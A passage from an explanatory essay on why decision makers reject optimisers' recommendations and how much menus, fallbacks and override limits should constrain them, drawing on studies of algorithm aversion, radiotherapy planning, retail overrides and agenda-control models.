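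The University of Michigan's *Americans prioritized preventing lockdown harms over COVID-19 deaths* (2025) describes a study by the psychologist Terri Conley. More than 1,000 people aged 18 to 92 imagined being in charge of public health and chose which of two harms to prevent. Three-quarters chose to prevent child abuse rather than COVID deaths, 66% chose to prevent domestic violence, and 55% chose to prevent deaths caused by an economic downturn. When all three harms were set against COVID deaths, 90% chose to prevent the three harms.

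These are large majorities, but they don't show how many extra deaths people would accept to prevent a given number of abuse cases. The University of Michigan release doesn't give the number of victims on either side of the choice, and someone who would accept one extra death to prevent a thousand cases of abuse might not accept a thousand deaths to prevent one case. Both options behind the 55% result involve deaths, so that result doesn't show how people weigh suffering. People may have cared about who would die, or felt more responsible for deaths that a policy caused than for deaths from a virus.

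A European study did give figures for its options. In *The relative value of mental health for pandemic response*, Lorant, Nicaise and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,615 members of the public in eight countries and 145 people who had helped manage the pandemic, such as civil servants and scientific advisers. Each person saw six pairs of imaginary countries that differed in four outcomes, and from each pair chose the country whose strategy they preferred.

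| Outcome | Levels offered | Weight, public | Weight, people involved in policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly hospital admissions per 100,000 people | 1, 7 or 14 | 30% | 33% |
| Workers who lose their jobs | 5%, 10% or 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Fall in people's movements | 15%, 40% or 85% | 14% | 2% |
| Increase in psychological distress | 10%, 20% or 40% | 33% | 39% |

The researchers estimated how strongly each level of an outcome affected people's choices, then calculated each outcome's weight by dividing the size of its effects by the total for all four outcomes. Across the whole sample, distress had a weight of 34% and hospital admissions 30%. On average, people wanted 0.61 fewer weekly admissions per 100,000 in return for a 1% increase in distress. If that rate holds throughout the range, they would want 6.1 fewer in return for a 10% increase.

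The weights depend on the levels the researchers chose. At a rate of 0.61, the difference between the lowest and highest levels of distress is worth about 18 admissions, but admissions varied by only 13 in the survey. If the survey had included a country with 30 admissions, hospital care would probably have had the greater weight. So the study shows that people cared a good deal about distress at the levels it described, but not that they generally value mental health above physical health.

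The model also left out deaths, and including them can change what people give most weight to. In *Navigating Public Policy Responses to a Pandemic*, Finkelstein, Ozdemir and colleagues asked 547 adults to choose between scenarios that varied in deaths, long-term complications, household income, and anxiety or depression. Preventing deaths mattered most to them. In return for 300 fewer deaths, they would accept a 3.2% higher rate of anxiety or depression in society, or a 2.7% higher personal risk of it.

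This is consistent with the European result, because a hospital admission is usually less serious than a death. It conflicts with a simple reading of the Michigan study, in which most people let COVID deaths happen to prevent something else. But abuse is a different kind of harm from anxiety, and people may feel a particular duty to protect children. "Suffering" covers too many kinds of harm for researchers to assign it a single weight from one survey.

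None of these surveys offered participants plans that an optimiser had found by searching for the best score. Lorant and colleagues used software to choose the combinations of outcomes, but they did so to make the answers informative. Their participants had to choose one of the two countries, so nobody could refuse both. The surveys can show that people care about something a policy model might omit, but not that they would reject the model's proposal because of that omission.

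Lorant and colleagues came a little closer to this when they asked about real policies. They had people rate how eight restrictions affected mental health and name one that governments should avoid in future. Lockdowns had the worst rating overall, and the public was also most likely to want them avoided. People involved in policy most wanted to avoid school closures, which nearly all of them considered harmful to mental health. This fits the idea that people object to policies because the policies cause distress, but distress may not have been the main reason, since lockdowns also put people out of work and restrict freedom, and school closures interrupt children's education.

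People involved in managing the pandemic gave more weight to distress than the public did. But those among them who reported having a lot of influence over decisions gave it less weight than their less influential colleagues. The difference was small and relied on people's own accounts of their influence. If the difference is real, an official who approves a plan may be less troubled by the distress it causes than many of the people who advised her.

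## How can one tell why a person rejected an option?

Nobody can rerun the foot-and-mouth epidemic to find out how much each of the critics' reasons mattered. But with invented plans, researchers can change only one feature of a choice and see whether people's answers change.

Suppose the livestock minister must choose between two plans. Plan A costs £100 million and causes 90 units of suffering, while plan D costs £108 million and causes 30. The optimiser recommends A because it is cheaper. The minister rejects A and chooses D.

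### Eight reasons for the same refusal

The obvious explanation is an omitted value, since the minister cares about suffering and the optimiser didn't count it. She may instead know a fact that the model omits, such as the bridge closure that makes A more expensive than predicted. She may feel algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept a recommendation because it comes from an algorithm. Or she may object to maximising itself, because she thinks neither people nor machines should settle a moral question by looking for the best score.

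Other explanations have less to do with the optimiser. Plan A might bankrupt farms in her constituency, which would give her a selfish reason to refuse it. The ministry may have relied on vaccination in the last outbreak, which would make D feel normal to her. She may have misread the table. Her answer may also be partly noise, meaning she would have chosen differently on another day for no particular reason.

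Each explanation predicts that a different change would affect her answer.

| Explanation | What should make her more willing to accept A |
|---|---|
| Omitted value | Learning that A causes no more suffering than D |
| Omitted fact | Learning that the bridge has reopened |
| Algorithm aversion | Learning that an official recommended A |
| Objection to maximising | Learning that whoever recommended A used judgement and did not just look for the best score |
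| Self-interest | Moving the burden of A away from her constituency |
| Attachment to the present arrangement | Learning that A is what the ministry usually does |
| Misunderstanding | A clearer explanation of the figures |
| Noise | Nothing in particular, although she may answer differently if asked again |

Several explanations can be true at once, so the aim is to estimate how much each contributes. Some are hard to tell apart in conversation. A minister who says she doesn't trust the computer may dislike computers in general or suspect that this one ignored the animals.

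### An experiment with plans A and D

Researchers could separate concern about suffering from dislike of the machine by asking volunteers to play the minister. Each volunteer chooses between A, the recommended plan, and D, an alternative. Half the volunteers read that an experienced official recommended A, and the other half that a computer program did.

The researchers also vary the suffering figures. Within each half, a third of the volunteers see the original figures (90 for A and 30 for D), a third see 30 for both plans, and a third see none. The costs stay the same. The researchers assign volunteers to the six groups at random, so any large difference between the groups' choices should come from what they read.

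If p is the probability that a person refuses A and chooses D, a simple model of the choice is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + sΔ + mM.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of refusal, which is zero when refusal and acceptance are equally likely and rises as refusal becomes more likely. Δ is the extra suffering under A, which is 60 with the original figures and 0 when the figures are equal. M is 1 if a program recommended A and 0 if an official did. The coefficient s is the change in the log-odds for each extra unit of suffering, and m is the change when a program rather than an official recommends A. The constant a covers everything else, including the £8 million that A saves. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used a model of the same general form, with a weight for each feature, to study how people choose between kidney patients.

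The table shows what the researchers would find using the invented values a = −1.4, s = 0.03 and m = 0.5. The row for hidden figures assumes people guess that A causes 20 more units of suffering than D.

| Suffering figures | Refuse A when an official recommends it | Refuse A when a program recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20% | 29% |
| Hidden | 31% | 43% |
| Original | 60% | 71% |

Here both suffering and the source matter. Dividing m by s gives about 17, so the program's involvement puts people off about as much as 17 extra units of suffering would. The two columns would be the same if people cared only about suffering, and the rows would be the same if they cared only about the source.

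Hiding the figures doesn't remove suffering from the decision, because people can guess them. Researchers can use the model to work out the average guess. When an official recommends A, hiding the figures raises the log-odds by 0.6 compared with showing equal ones, and showing the original figures raises them by 1.8. The first increase is a third of the second, so people are behaving as if the difference in suffering were 20 units instead of 60.

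People may also guess that a program's plan is crueller than an official's. If they do, the gap between the columns, measured in log-odds, would be wider when the figures are hidden. The extra gap would look like algorithm aversion but come from concern about suffering. Researchers should therefore measure aversion using the groups that saw the figures.

The experiment would need about 280 people in each of those two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 60% and 71% at the usual 5% significance level.

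They could learn more by varying the cost as well. If c measures how strongly each extra £1 million puts people off D, then s/c is the weight w from the earlier examples. With s at 0.03 and c at 0.06, w is 0.5, so people would pay £500,000 to prevent one unit of suffering. The ratio is easier to compare between groups than s alone, because tired volunteers who answer less consistently will tend to have smaller values of both s and c, even if they care about the animals as much as everyone else.

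Testing the other explanations requires further variations. The researchers could randomly tell some volunteers that A would close their own farm, or that the ministry used D last time. They could mention the bridge closure to some, test whether everyone understood the figures, and show the same pair again a week later. If they randomise each variation separately, they can estimate its average effect without needing a separate full group for every combination.

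None of the experiments discussed below varies both the amount of suffering and the source of the plan. The closest one varies the source and the method of deciding, but keeps the potential harm the same.

### When people object to maximising

That experiment is one of five in Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*. They define maximising as using the available information to get the best expected result on an outcome chosen in advance. They suspected that people expect algorithms to maximise, and dislike this approach for decisions that could harm someone or restrict their rights or resources.

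Study 1 tested the expectation. Each of 707 people read about one of seven decisions a health insurer makes, such as which customers should get advertisements or whether to cover a prescribed medicine. They rated how likely an employee and an algorithm each were to consider only data and measurable outcomes when deciding. On a five-point scale, they rated the algorithm 0.83 points higher on average, and the gap was similar for all seven decisions.

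In Study 2, another 706 people imagined that their insurer was thinking of giving one of these decisions to an algorithm. They rated how likely they would be to switch insurers, from 1 (would not switch) to 5 (would switch). The average was 1.81 for advertisements and 3.38 for prescriptions. People were more willing to switch if they saw the decision as a matter of right and wrong, and if they thought maximising was an unacceptable way to make it. But they rated maximising after saying whether they would switch, so a general dislike of the algorithm could have influenced both answers.

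Studies 3a and 3b, with 201 and 405 people, used six decisions about which of two groups should get something, from a shop's flyer to a helicopter rescue in a flood. Participants read that a person and an algorithm would perform equally well, then rated which they would rather have decide, from 1 (only the person) to 7 (only the algorithm). For the decision they considered most moral, the average was about 3.1 in Study 3a and 3.2 in Study 3b, a mild preference for the person. For the least moral, it was about 4.4 in one study and 4.5 in the other, a slight preference for the algorithm. In Study 3b, the link with morality remained after Dietvorst and Bartels controlled for how important people thought each decision was.

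These results leave open whether people dislike the algorithm or the way they expect it to decide. Study 4 separated the two by telling 1,605 people that an insurer needed a new way to decide which medicines to cover. Some read that a new employee would decide, and others that an algorithm would. Half of each group also read that the insurer would train the new decision maker to maximise "specific concrete measures of outcomes", using only measurable costs and benefits. The table gives average willingness to switch insurers, excluding people who failed a comprehension check.

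| Decision maker | No mention of maximising | Trained to maximise |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |

Training the employee to maximise raised willingness to switch by 0.56 points, so people objected to the method even when a human used it. Training the algorithm raised it by only 0.17, probably because many people already assumed that an algorithm would maximise. The gap between algorithm and employee fell from 0.81 to 0.42 when people read that both would maximise, so beliefs about the method could account for roughly half of the apparent algorithm aversion. The rest could be dislike of algorithms or, as Dietvorst and Bartels suggest, a belief that a trained employee will still consider other things.

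A person might reject an optimiser's plan because of how the optimiser chose it, even if the objective left nothing out. Dietvorst and Bartels give two possible reasons. Maximising applies one goal to every case, while people often decide what matters most after looking at the details. It can also favour an act that breaks a moral rule, such as "do no harm", if the act leads to a better total. For example, a farmer who believes it is wrong to kill healthy animals may still object to a plan that kills them after the ministry adds suffering to its objective.

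However, Study 4 doesn't fully separate an objection to maximising from an objection to a missing value. Participants did not know which outcomes the insurer would maximise, and some may have assumed it would maximise profit. Others may have worried that "measurable" costs and benefits would leave out pain. These people might be satisfied with an insurer that maximised the right outcomes.

The livestock experiment could test this by changing the recommendation. Suppose the ministry minimises cost plus 0.5 × suffering, which makes D the best plan. Half the volunteers read that an official chose D by calculating this total, and the other half read that she chose it after considering the case as a whole. Everyone sees the same figures for cost and suffering. If more people refuse D when the official calculated the total, they are reacting to the method, because the objective now includes suffering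 and favours the plan that spares the animals.

The people in Study 4 imagined being customers of a company that made a decision for them, whereas a minister choosing from a menu of proposals makes the final decision herself. Chicago Booth reports that Dietvorst advises organisations to consider giving a human the final say when a decision has a clear moral impact. People who object to an algorithm deciding may object less to one that only proposes, but the studies didn't test this.

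### How much does the source matter?

Algorithm aversion is far from universal. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) summarises a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier results) of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. People tended to prefer AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and did not think the decision needed to consider individual circumstances. Otherwise, they tended to prefer a human. For example, patients may want a doctor to diagnose skin cancer even if an AI system is more accurate, because they want someone to consider their particular situation.

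So m probably varies from person to person. A minister choosing a national policy may see no need for individual treatment and accept a program's advice, while a farmer may want somebody to look at her herd before deciding whether to slaughter it. m also depends on the alternative, so a farmer who thinks local officials favour their friends might prefer the program.

The meta-analysis also found that people reacted more favourably to AI in studies that measured attitudes than in studies that measured behaviour. A survey could therefore underestimate how often people will refuse a program's plan when they have to act on it.

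Self-interest may matter more than who or what recommended the option. *Ruled by robots*, from the University of Portsmouth, describes an experiment on redistributing money in which people's ratings of decisions depended mainly on their own material interests and their ideas of fairness. They tolerated decisions that differed somewhat from their ideal, but reacted very badly to any that didn't fit an established principle of fairness. If the same is true of livestock plans, a farmer who would lose her herd under A might refuse it whoever recommended it. Researchers who recruited only farmers could mistake this for concern about suffering unless they also varied whose animals would die.

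People can also reject good advice from an algorithm when no moral question arises. Lee and Sinchaisri, in *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, studied a game in which players manage a virtual kitchen and try to finish orders quickly. After the chef leaves, an algorithm advises having the server cook two of the four burgers, although the server is a slow cook. In an earlier experiment with 1,011 players, between 24% and 48% followed this tip, while between 83% and 88% followed a tip from previous players to have the server cook only once. Yet 19% of those who received the algorithm's tip found the best possible solution by the final round, compared with fewer than 1% of the others.

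The two tips gave different advice, so the gap in adoption doesn't measure aversion to algorithms. Lee and Sinchaisri examined comments from 247 players who received the algorithm's tip. Many thought it made no sense to give more cooking to a slow worker. Some tried the tip, got a worse result and gave up, while others couldn't fit it into their strategy. One asked whether chopping counted as cooking, and another worried about losing bonuses. Several of these players had misunderstood the tip or were protecting their pay, but a researcher who saw only the refusals might have attributed them to distrust of machines.

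Some players ignored the tip at first and adopted it when their own approach failed. Similarly, a minister might refuse D at first sight because spending more to control an outbreak seems wasteful, then accept it after comparing it with the alternatives. Her first refusal would therefore be weak evidence about her values.

### When real patients are at stake

Volunteers who play a minister know that no animals will suffer because of their choice. A study of cancer treatment gives some idea of how much this could matter. McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment*, asked doctors to choose between two radiotherapy plans for the same prostate cancer patient, one made by a machine-learning program and one by hospital staff. The program based each new plan on those of similar patients in a database of 99 earlier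 treatments, rather than searching for the best score on a stated objective.

In one phase of the study, the doctors compared plans for 50 patients who had already been treated, so their choices could not affect those patients' care. In the other, they compared plans for 50 patients who were about to start treatment, and each patient received the plan the doctor chose.

| Phase | Machine plan acceptable | Machine plan chosen |
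|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 92% | 83% |
| Real treatment | 86% | 61% |

The doctors chose the machine's plans much less often when real treatment depended on their choice, although they still found most of the plans acceptable. Hospital Healthcare gives a p-value of 0.02 for the fall from 83% to 61%, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 2% of the time.

Ordinary algorithm aversion is an unlikely explanation. The doctors didn't know which plans came from the machine, according to UHN's *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021), a press release from the hospital network where the study took place. Experienced doctors might still have recognised the machine's style, but they would have had the same chance to do so in the simulation, so recognition alone can't explain the change.

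Tom Purdie, one of the researchers, suggested in an interview for *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine* (Borfitz, 2021) that habit played a part. He said that when the two plans were of similar quality, the doctors seemed to return to treatments like those they had used before. This would be attachment to the present arrangement, and it fits the small change in acceptability, because a doctor can find an unfamiliar plan acceptable and still choose the familiar one.

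The study didn't test that idea, and there are other possible explanations. Doctors may have looked harder at the plans when a patient's health depended on them, and noticed something they had missed in the simulation. The two phases also involved different patients. Although the groups were similar in age and disease, the machine may have happened to do better on the first. To separate these explanations, researchers could have two doctors judge each new pair of plans, randomly assigning one to choose the patient's treatment and the other to choose as an exercise.

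Despite the fall in preference, doctors still chose the program's plans more often than not, and UHN says the hospital went on to use machine-generated plans for most of its prostate cancer patients. McIntosh and Purdie receive royalties connected with the technology, so they have a stake in its success, but they had no financial reason to exaggerate the fall.

The choice can also depend on which doctor makes it. In *Evaluation of deep learning‐based automated radiotherapy planning for early‐stage lung cancer*, two oncologists compared the same 16 pairs of automated and manual plans and agreed on only 11. For tumours near the edge of the lung, one preferred the automated plan in 62.5% of cases and the other in 37.5%, although all the automated plans were acceptable for clinical use. If one group of people had judged the automated plans and another the manual plans, a difference between the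 judges could have looked like a difference between the plans. The livestock experiment therefore needs many volunteers, or volunteers who each judge several versions of the choice.

### Can people say why they chose?

Asking the minister for her reasons would be much quicker than running an experiment. It can reveal considerations that researchers would not have thought to vary, but people's accounts of their own decisions may be incomplete.

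Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney. The participants said which facts about a patient should matter, then chose between two patients at a time and explained their choices. Four changed their opinions during the interview. One had said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't count, but started to treat it as a sign of future quality of life when faced with a difficult choice. Six were uncertain about their judgements, and some of them said more information might change their minds.

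Many participants said they gave each factor a weight but couldn't state the exact weights. In most cases, their descriptions of their strategies didn't fully explain their reasoning. Two participants had unclear or inconsistent strategies. Keswani and colleagues suggest that the interview may not have gathered enough information from them, or that they may have used factors they didn't mention.

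The interviews also raise a problem for the model with one coefficient for suffering, which assumes that each extra unit has the same effect on the log-odds. Half the participants did not treat every factor this way. One of them cared whether a patient had children but not how many, because the suffering would be enormous whether one child lost a parent or two did. A minister might similarly see 85 and 90 units of suffering as equally intolerable, and 30 as acceptable. Researchers could test for this by showing some volunteers intermediate figures, such as 50 or 70 units for A, to see whether refusals rise steadily or jump at some point.

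In the larger kidney study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, 404 people took part in three to five sessions over no more than two weeks. In each session, they chose one patient from each of 60 pairs. Those who completed all five sessions then rated how much each factor had influenced them. Keswani and colleagues compared these ratings with the weights that best explained the choices. The people with the most consistent answers tended to rely on only a few factors, but they reported that more had mattered. A minister who says she refused A because of suffering, fairness and public opinion may likewise have decided almost entirely on suffering. However, the weights came from a simple model that may have missed some of the ways people used the other factors.

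The researchers also repeated six pairs throughout the study, with the patients and their details in a new order each time. On average, people changed their answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when nearly all the factors favoured one patient, and less consistent when some factors favoured each. In the livestock example, a minister who would pay about £133,000 to prevent one unit of suffering would be close to indifferent between A and D, so her choice could easily vary from day to day. A minister who would pay £500,000 should choose D fairly reliably.

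Repeating the question can reduce the effect of noise. Suppose someone gives her usual answer 85% of the time and her slips are independent of each other. A researcher who asks once will get the unusual answer 15% of the time. Asking three times and taking the majority answer reduces that to about 6%.

But a changed answer isn't always noise. Over the sessions, some people relied more and more on the factor that mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired and looking for a shortcut, or practice may have helped them decide what they valued. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone can't show which it was. Averaging all of a person's answers may mix a view they have abandoned with the one they now hold, so it would help to ask them about the change.

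The kidney study shows that researchers can fit a model to one person if she makes enough choices. A real minister may choose only once, which is too few choices to fit a model. An adviser can still use the logic of the experiment by asking her whether she would accept A if it caused only 30 units of suffering, and whether she would accept it with its suffering unchanged if an official had recommended it. She could be wrong about how she would react, but if she answers yes to the first question and no to the second, the adviser has better evidence that she refused A because of the suffering than if she had only said she didn't trust the computer.

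## How much should the menu limit the person who chooses?

An adviser who knows why the minister refused plan A can look for a plan she would accept. By then, the system's designer has decided how many plans she sees, whether she can refuse them all, and whether anyone can overrule her. Tight limits protect her from her mistakes, but they stop her from acting on anything the objective leaves out.

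### The case for a narrow menu

People often reject good advice. In *Adopting "blackbox" engineering advice*, Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert (2025) showed engineers pairs of designs for a jet engine bracket and asked which was better. In one experiment the engineers balanced strength against weight, and in the other they also considered manufacturing time. A simulated AI system suggested one design from each pair. When it suggested the better design, the engineers followed its advice less often than expected, and often chose worse designs as a result.

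This may overstate the engineers' mistakes. The researchers ranked 381 designs by finding the Pareto front, removing it, finding the front of what remained, and so on, and they counted a design from an earlier front as better. Every design in a later front is worse than some design in an earlier one, but not necessarily worse than the design shown beside it. If each design in a pair was better than the other on some objective, an engineer who cared mainly about weight could have had a good reason to pick the lower-ranked one.

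A compulsory action set, like the one in the wildfire game, doesn't depend on people's willingness to take advice. But the designer has to choose ε, which sets the width of the menu. Straitouri and colleagues do this with a bandit algorithm, a method that tries different options and gradually concentrates on those that do well:

1. Split the range from 0 to 1 into two halves, and have people play several games with ε at the midpoint of each half (0.25 and 0.75).
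2. Compare the average rewards, and discard a half if its average is too far below the best.
3. Split whatever remains in half and repeat, with more games at each midpoint, until the budget of games runs out.

With the settings they used, each midpoint gets 4 games in the first round, 16 in the second and 64 in the third. Testing only midpoints makes sense because Straitouri and colleagues prove that a small change in ε can't change the average reward by much. The proof relies on the random boost that the system gives the lower-scoring actions. The boost makes the chance of admitting a new action rise gradually with ε, when otherwise a tiny increase could suddenly admit it.

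In their experiment, 1,600 people played ten games each, with menus of various widths. At the best width (ε near 0.1), the average reward was 29.65% higher than when people played without the system and 2.31% higher than when the AI agent played alone. The agent was much better at the game than unaided people, so most of the improvement came from its scores, but the players' choices also contributed. When the researchers ran the bandit algorithm on the recorded games, it found the best width.

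If the tuning works, the system should do at least as well as either the person or the agent alone, because ε can give the person anything from no freedom to complete freedom. This holds only for the game's own reward. The players had reason to accept that reward because the researchers doubled the pay of the top-scoring 10%.

Suppose a ministry used the same method to tune the livestock menu, with low cost as the reward. The minister would pay £500,000 to prevent one unit of suffering (w = 0.5), and she must choose from the plans she sees. The table rescales the six plans' costs so that A scores 1 and F scores 0, and it leaves out the random boost.

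| ε | Plans she can choose | Her choice | Cost (£ million) | Her total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A | 100 | 145 |
| 0.1 | A, B, C | C | 102 | 144.5 |
| 0.35 | A, B, C, D | D | 108 | 123 |
| 1 | All six | D | 108 | 123 |

If the algorithm chose the width that minimised cost, it would choose zero and leave her no choice. The ministry would see from its records that each restriction saved money. Minimising her total loss requires an ε of at least 0.32, the lowest value that puts D on the menu. The wildfire experiment couldn't detect this kind of loss because it measured only the game's reward. Straitouri and colleagues say that systems for high-stakes decisions would need to take account of safety and fairness.

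### What happens when companies block overrides?

Some companies have tested limits on experienced staff. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied a car parts retailer that used a program to decide which products to remove from which stores. Its merchants could overrule the program and keep a product. For 4,397 products, the retailer followed the program's decisions in a randomly chosen 15% of stores and the merchants' decisions in the rest.

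The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. They lowered it when a product's sales were mature or declining, but raised it when sales were still growing. One plausible reason is that a new product has little sales history for a program to use, so a merchant's knowledge of the market is more useful.

A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite overall result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that merchants raised profitability by 4.92% when they could adjust the forecasts used by an inventory program. The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, according to the paper's web appendix.

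The merchants in the later experiment corrected the program's inputs and let it work out the consequences, while those in the earlier one overruled its recommendations. This suggests that people do better when they supply a missing fact than when they redo the whole calculation. But the two experiments involved different decisions, so the comparison can't establish that correcting inputs is always better.

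Correcting the model's inputs would help the minister when it omits a fact, such as the closed bridge, but not when it omits suffering. Because the model counts only cost, she would have to enter a false cost to get D.

Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, tested whether it could block only the bad overrides. Its program sets a discount for each product in each country, and managers who specialise in particular kinds of clothing can increase it. The managers may know about a new trend before it appears in the data. But they always propose the same discount for every country, while the program can vary it.

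In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) report two experiments in which Zalando blocked these discounts for a random selection of products. The managers did not know about the first experiment, which covered only the half of their discounts that ranked worst on predicted profit margins. The second covered discounts of any predicted quality. The table shows the average effect of blocking on products that would otherwise have received a manager's discount.

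| Effect of blocking | Discounts predicted to do worst | All discounts |
|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Number of sales | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | No clear effect |

The 237% profit figure is less dramatic than it looks, because some of these products lost money under the managers' discounts and the overall baseline profit was probably small. In the second experiment, blocking the better half of the discounts reduced profit. Huelden and colleagues conclude that the company could do best by blocking some overrides and allowing others.

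Three of the four authors worked for Zalando. Each experiment also lasted only about two weeks, so it may have missed the benefit of, for example, cutting a coat's price to avoid unsold stock at the end of the season. Still, the effect of overrides is much easier to judge from random assignment than from a comparison of products that managers did and didn't discount.

The retail experiments all measured people's performance by how much they helped the company earn. They are good evidence about facts the optimiser leaves out, such as a fashion trend, but an override made for any other reason would count as a mistake if it reduced profit. For example, a merchant who kept a slow-selling brake part in a remote store so that local drivers could repair their cars would lower the average performance.

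Selective blocking can make this problem worse. If the ministry blocked every override that raised costs in its model, it would stop the minister switching from A to D, which costs £8 million more. It would also overrule her more often the more she cared about the animals.

Companies have reasons to keep people involved even when profit is all that matters. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention automatic pricing programs that priced a textbook at $23 million and put thousands of products on sale for £0.01. A person with no special knowledge of the market could have spotted either mistake.

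### When the proposer can predict a refusal

The livestock optimiser has so far offered the cheapest plans regardless of how the minister would respond. Suppose instead that its designers have programmed it to find the cheapest plan she will accept and to offer her only that one, to take or leave.

At w = 0.5, D is the cheapest plan that she prefers to the fallback, so the optimiser offers D. An optimiser that ignored her response would offer a plan she would refuse, and she would end up with the fallback, which she likes less than D.

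Now suppose the fallback gives her a loss of 150, perhaps because the ministry has no vets in reserve. She would accept A, at 145, so the optimiser offers A. D is still available and would give her a loss of only 123, but she never sees it. The plans and her values have not changed, but she gets a worse plan because her fallback is worse.

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed this kind of power in local politics. In their model, an official proposes a level of spending on a public service, such as schools, and voters approve or reject it. If a majority rejects it, spending reverts to a level set by law. The official wants to spend as much as possible, knows what the voters want, and faces no competing proposal. Each voter has a preferred level of spending and likes other levels less the further they are from it.

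Suppose there is one voter, who wants to spend $10 million and dislikes overspending exactly as much as underspending by the same amount. If the fallback is $8 million, she will accept anything up to $12 million. If it is $4 million, she will accept up to $16 million. If it is zero, the official can get $20 million, which is twice what she wants and leaves her no happier than if the service had closed.

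Romer and Rosenthal prove the result for any number of voters. If the fallback is below the median voter's preferred level and voters pay for it through the same tax system, lowering the fallback can't reduce the spending they approve and may increase it. Their example is a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the department can get voters to spend on the new one. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on how bad the old one was, provided a new bridge is worth building at all.

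They also apply the argument to proposals to review government programmes from a starting budget of zero, which are meant to eliminate waste. If legislators are unwilling to let an important programme close, an agency that controls the proposal can use the threat of closure to get a larger budget. A fallback budget above zero may restrain spending more effectively.

So the minister can benefit from a better fallback even if she never uses it. If the ministry recruited enough reserve vets to reduce the fallback's loss from 150 to 140, she would no longer accept A, which has a loss of 145. The optimiser would offer D instead, and her loss would fall by 22 to 123, although the fallback improved by only 10.

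The argument depends on the optimiser controlling the menu. A bad fallback would do the minister little harm if she could see all six plans herself or ask an independent analyst to search for others. The argument also depends on the optimiser predicting roughly what she will accept. If it overestimated her tolerance, it would offer A and she would refuse.

### Limits on the proposer

The minister can also restrict what the proposer may offer. In *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, Armstrong and Vickers (2010) study a principal who decides in advance which kinds of project an agent with different preferences may choose. She can check the chosen project, but she doesn't know what else was available.

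The person who chooses should forbid some projects even though they are better than nothing. A 2008 working paper by Armstrong and Vickers shows why, using the example of a regulator who approves company mergers and wants to maximise the total benefit to firms and consumers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm can propose either a merger that earns it £10 million and costs consumers £2 million, or one that earns it £6 million and saves consumers £5 million. The regulator prefers the second because its total benefit is £11 million rather than £8 million. The firm will propose the first if the regulator permits every merger with a positive total benefit, but will propose the second if the regulator forbids mergers that harm consumers.

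Under this rule, if the first merger is the only one possible, the regulator will block it and lose £8 million of benefit. Still, the principal should always forbid some worthwhile projects if the agent sometimes has more than one to choose from. She loses almost nothing by forbidding a project that is only just worthwhile, and the agent may then choose one that is much better for her.

In the model, the agent gets u from a project and the principal gets v + αu, where α is the weight she gives to the agent's interests. The best rule permits a project if v is at least a threshold r(u). If she permitted every worthwhile project, the threshold would be −αu. The best threshold equals −αu at u = 0 and exceeds it by more as u increases, so she should be most demanding about the projects the agent likes most.

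A simple case shows roughly how large the gain is. Suppose the agent always has two projects, and u and v are independent and uniformly distributed, u from 0 to 1 and v from −1 to 1. The principal gives the agent's interests no weight (α = 0). If she permits every project with v of at least 0, she gets 0.375 on average. Solving the equations in the working paper gives a threshold that rises from 0 to 0.24 and raises her average to 0.387. A flat limit of 0.15 is much easier to explain and gives her most of that gain, with an average of 0.385.

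The gain is only about 3% because the two sides' interests are unrelated in this case. It can be larger when they conflict. For example, if the minister with w = 0.5 and a fallback of 150 announces that she will refuse any plan that causes more than 50 units of suffering, the optimiser can no longer offer A. It offers D instead, and her loss falls from 145 to 123. If D were impossible, it would offer F, and her loss would be 132.5, still lower than under A. The rule would leave her worse off only if D and F were both impossible, because she would then get the fallback instead of A.

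Even if F were certainly impossible, the rule would be worthwhile as long as D had more than about a 19% chance of being possible. She would gain 22 if D were possible and lose 5 if it weren't.

But the rule works only if she keeps to it, and Armstrong and Vickers assume that the principal can. If the optimiser offers A anyway, she can reduce her loss from 150 to 145 by accepting it, and a proposer who expects her to accept will ignore the rule. A limit written into law would be more credible than a minister's promise, but harder to change if it proved to be a mistake.

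Armstrong and Vickers find that, under some conditions on the number of available projects, the principal should permit a larger share of projects if she gives more weight to the agent's interests, and a smaller share if the agent gains another source of projects. The second result matters for optimisers because they can search far more plans than a human adviser can. With so many plans, an optimiser probably has one that meets a strict standard, so the minister risks less by insisting on it.

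If the agent has to work to find projects, the principal may need to permit some that are bad for her, to make the search worth the agent's effort. This doesn't apply to a program, but it might apply to a private firm that draws up plans for the ministry. Armstrong and Vickers also cite an experiment in which people became less motivated when someone restricted their choices, an effect that their model leaves out.

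The same theory can justify limits on the minister. Suppose she is the agent and the public is the principal. If she might choose E to spare farms in her constituency from the slaughter in D, the public may want to forbid E before the outbreak begins. Under the theory, her limits should depend on what the public values, so a menu based on cost alone would serve the public badly if the public also cared about suffering.

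### When does a machine gain by allowing a veto?

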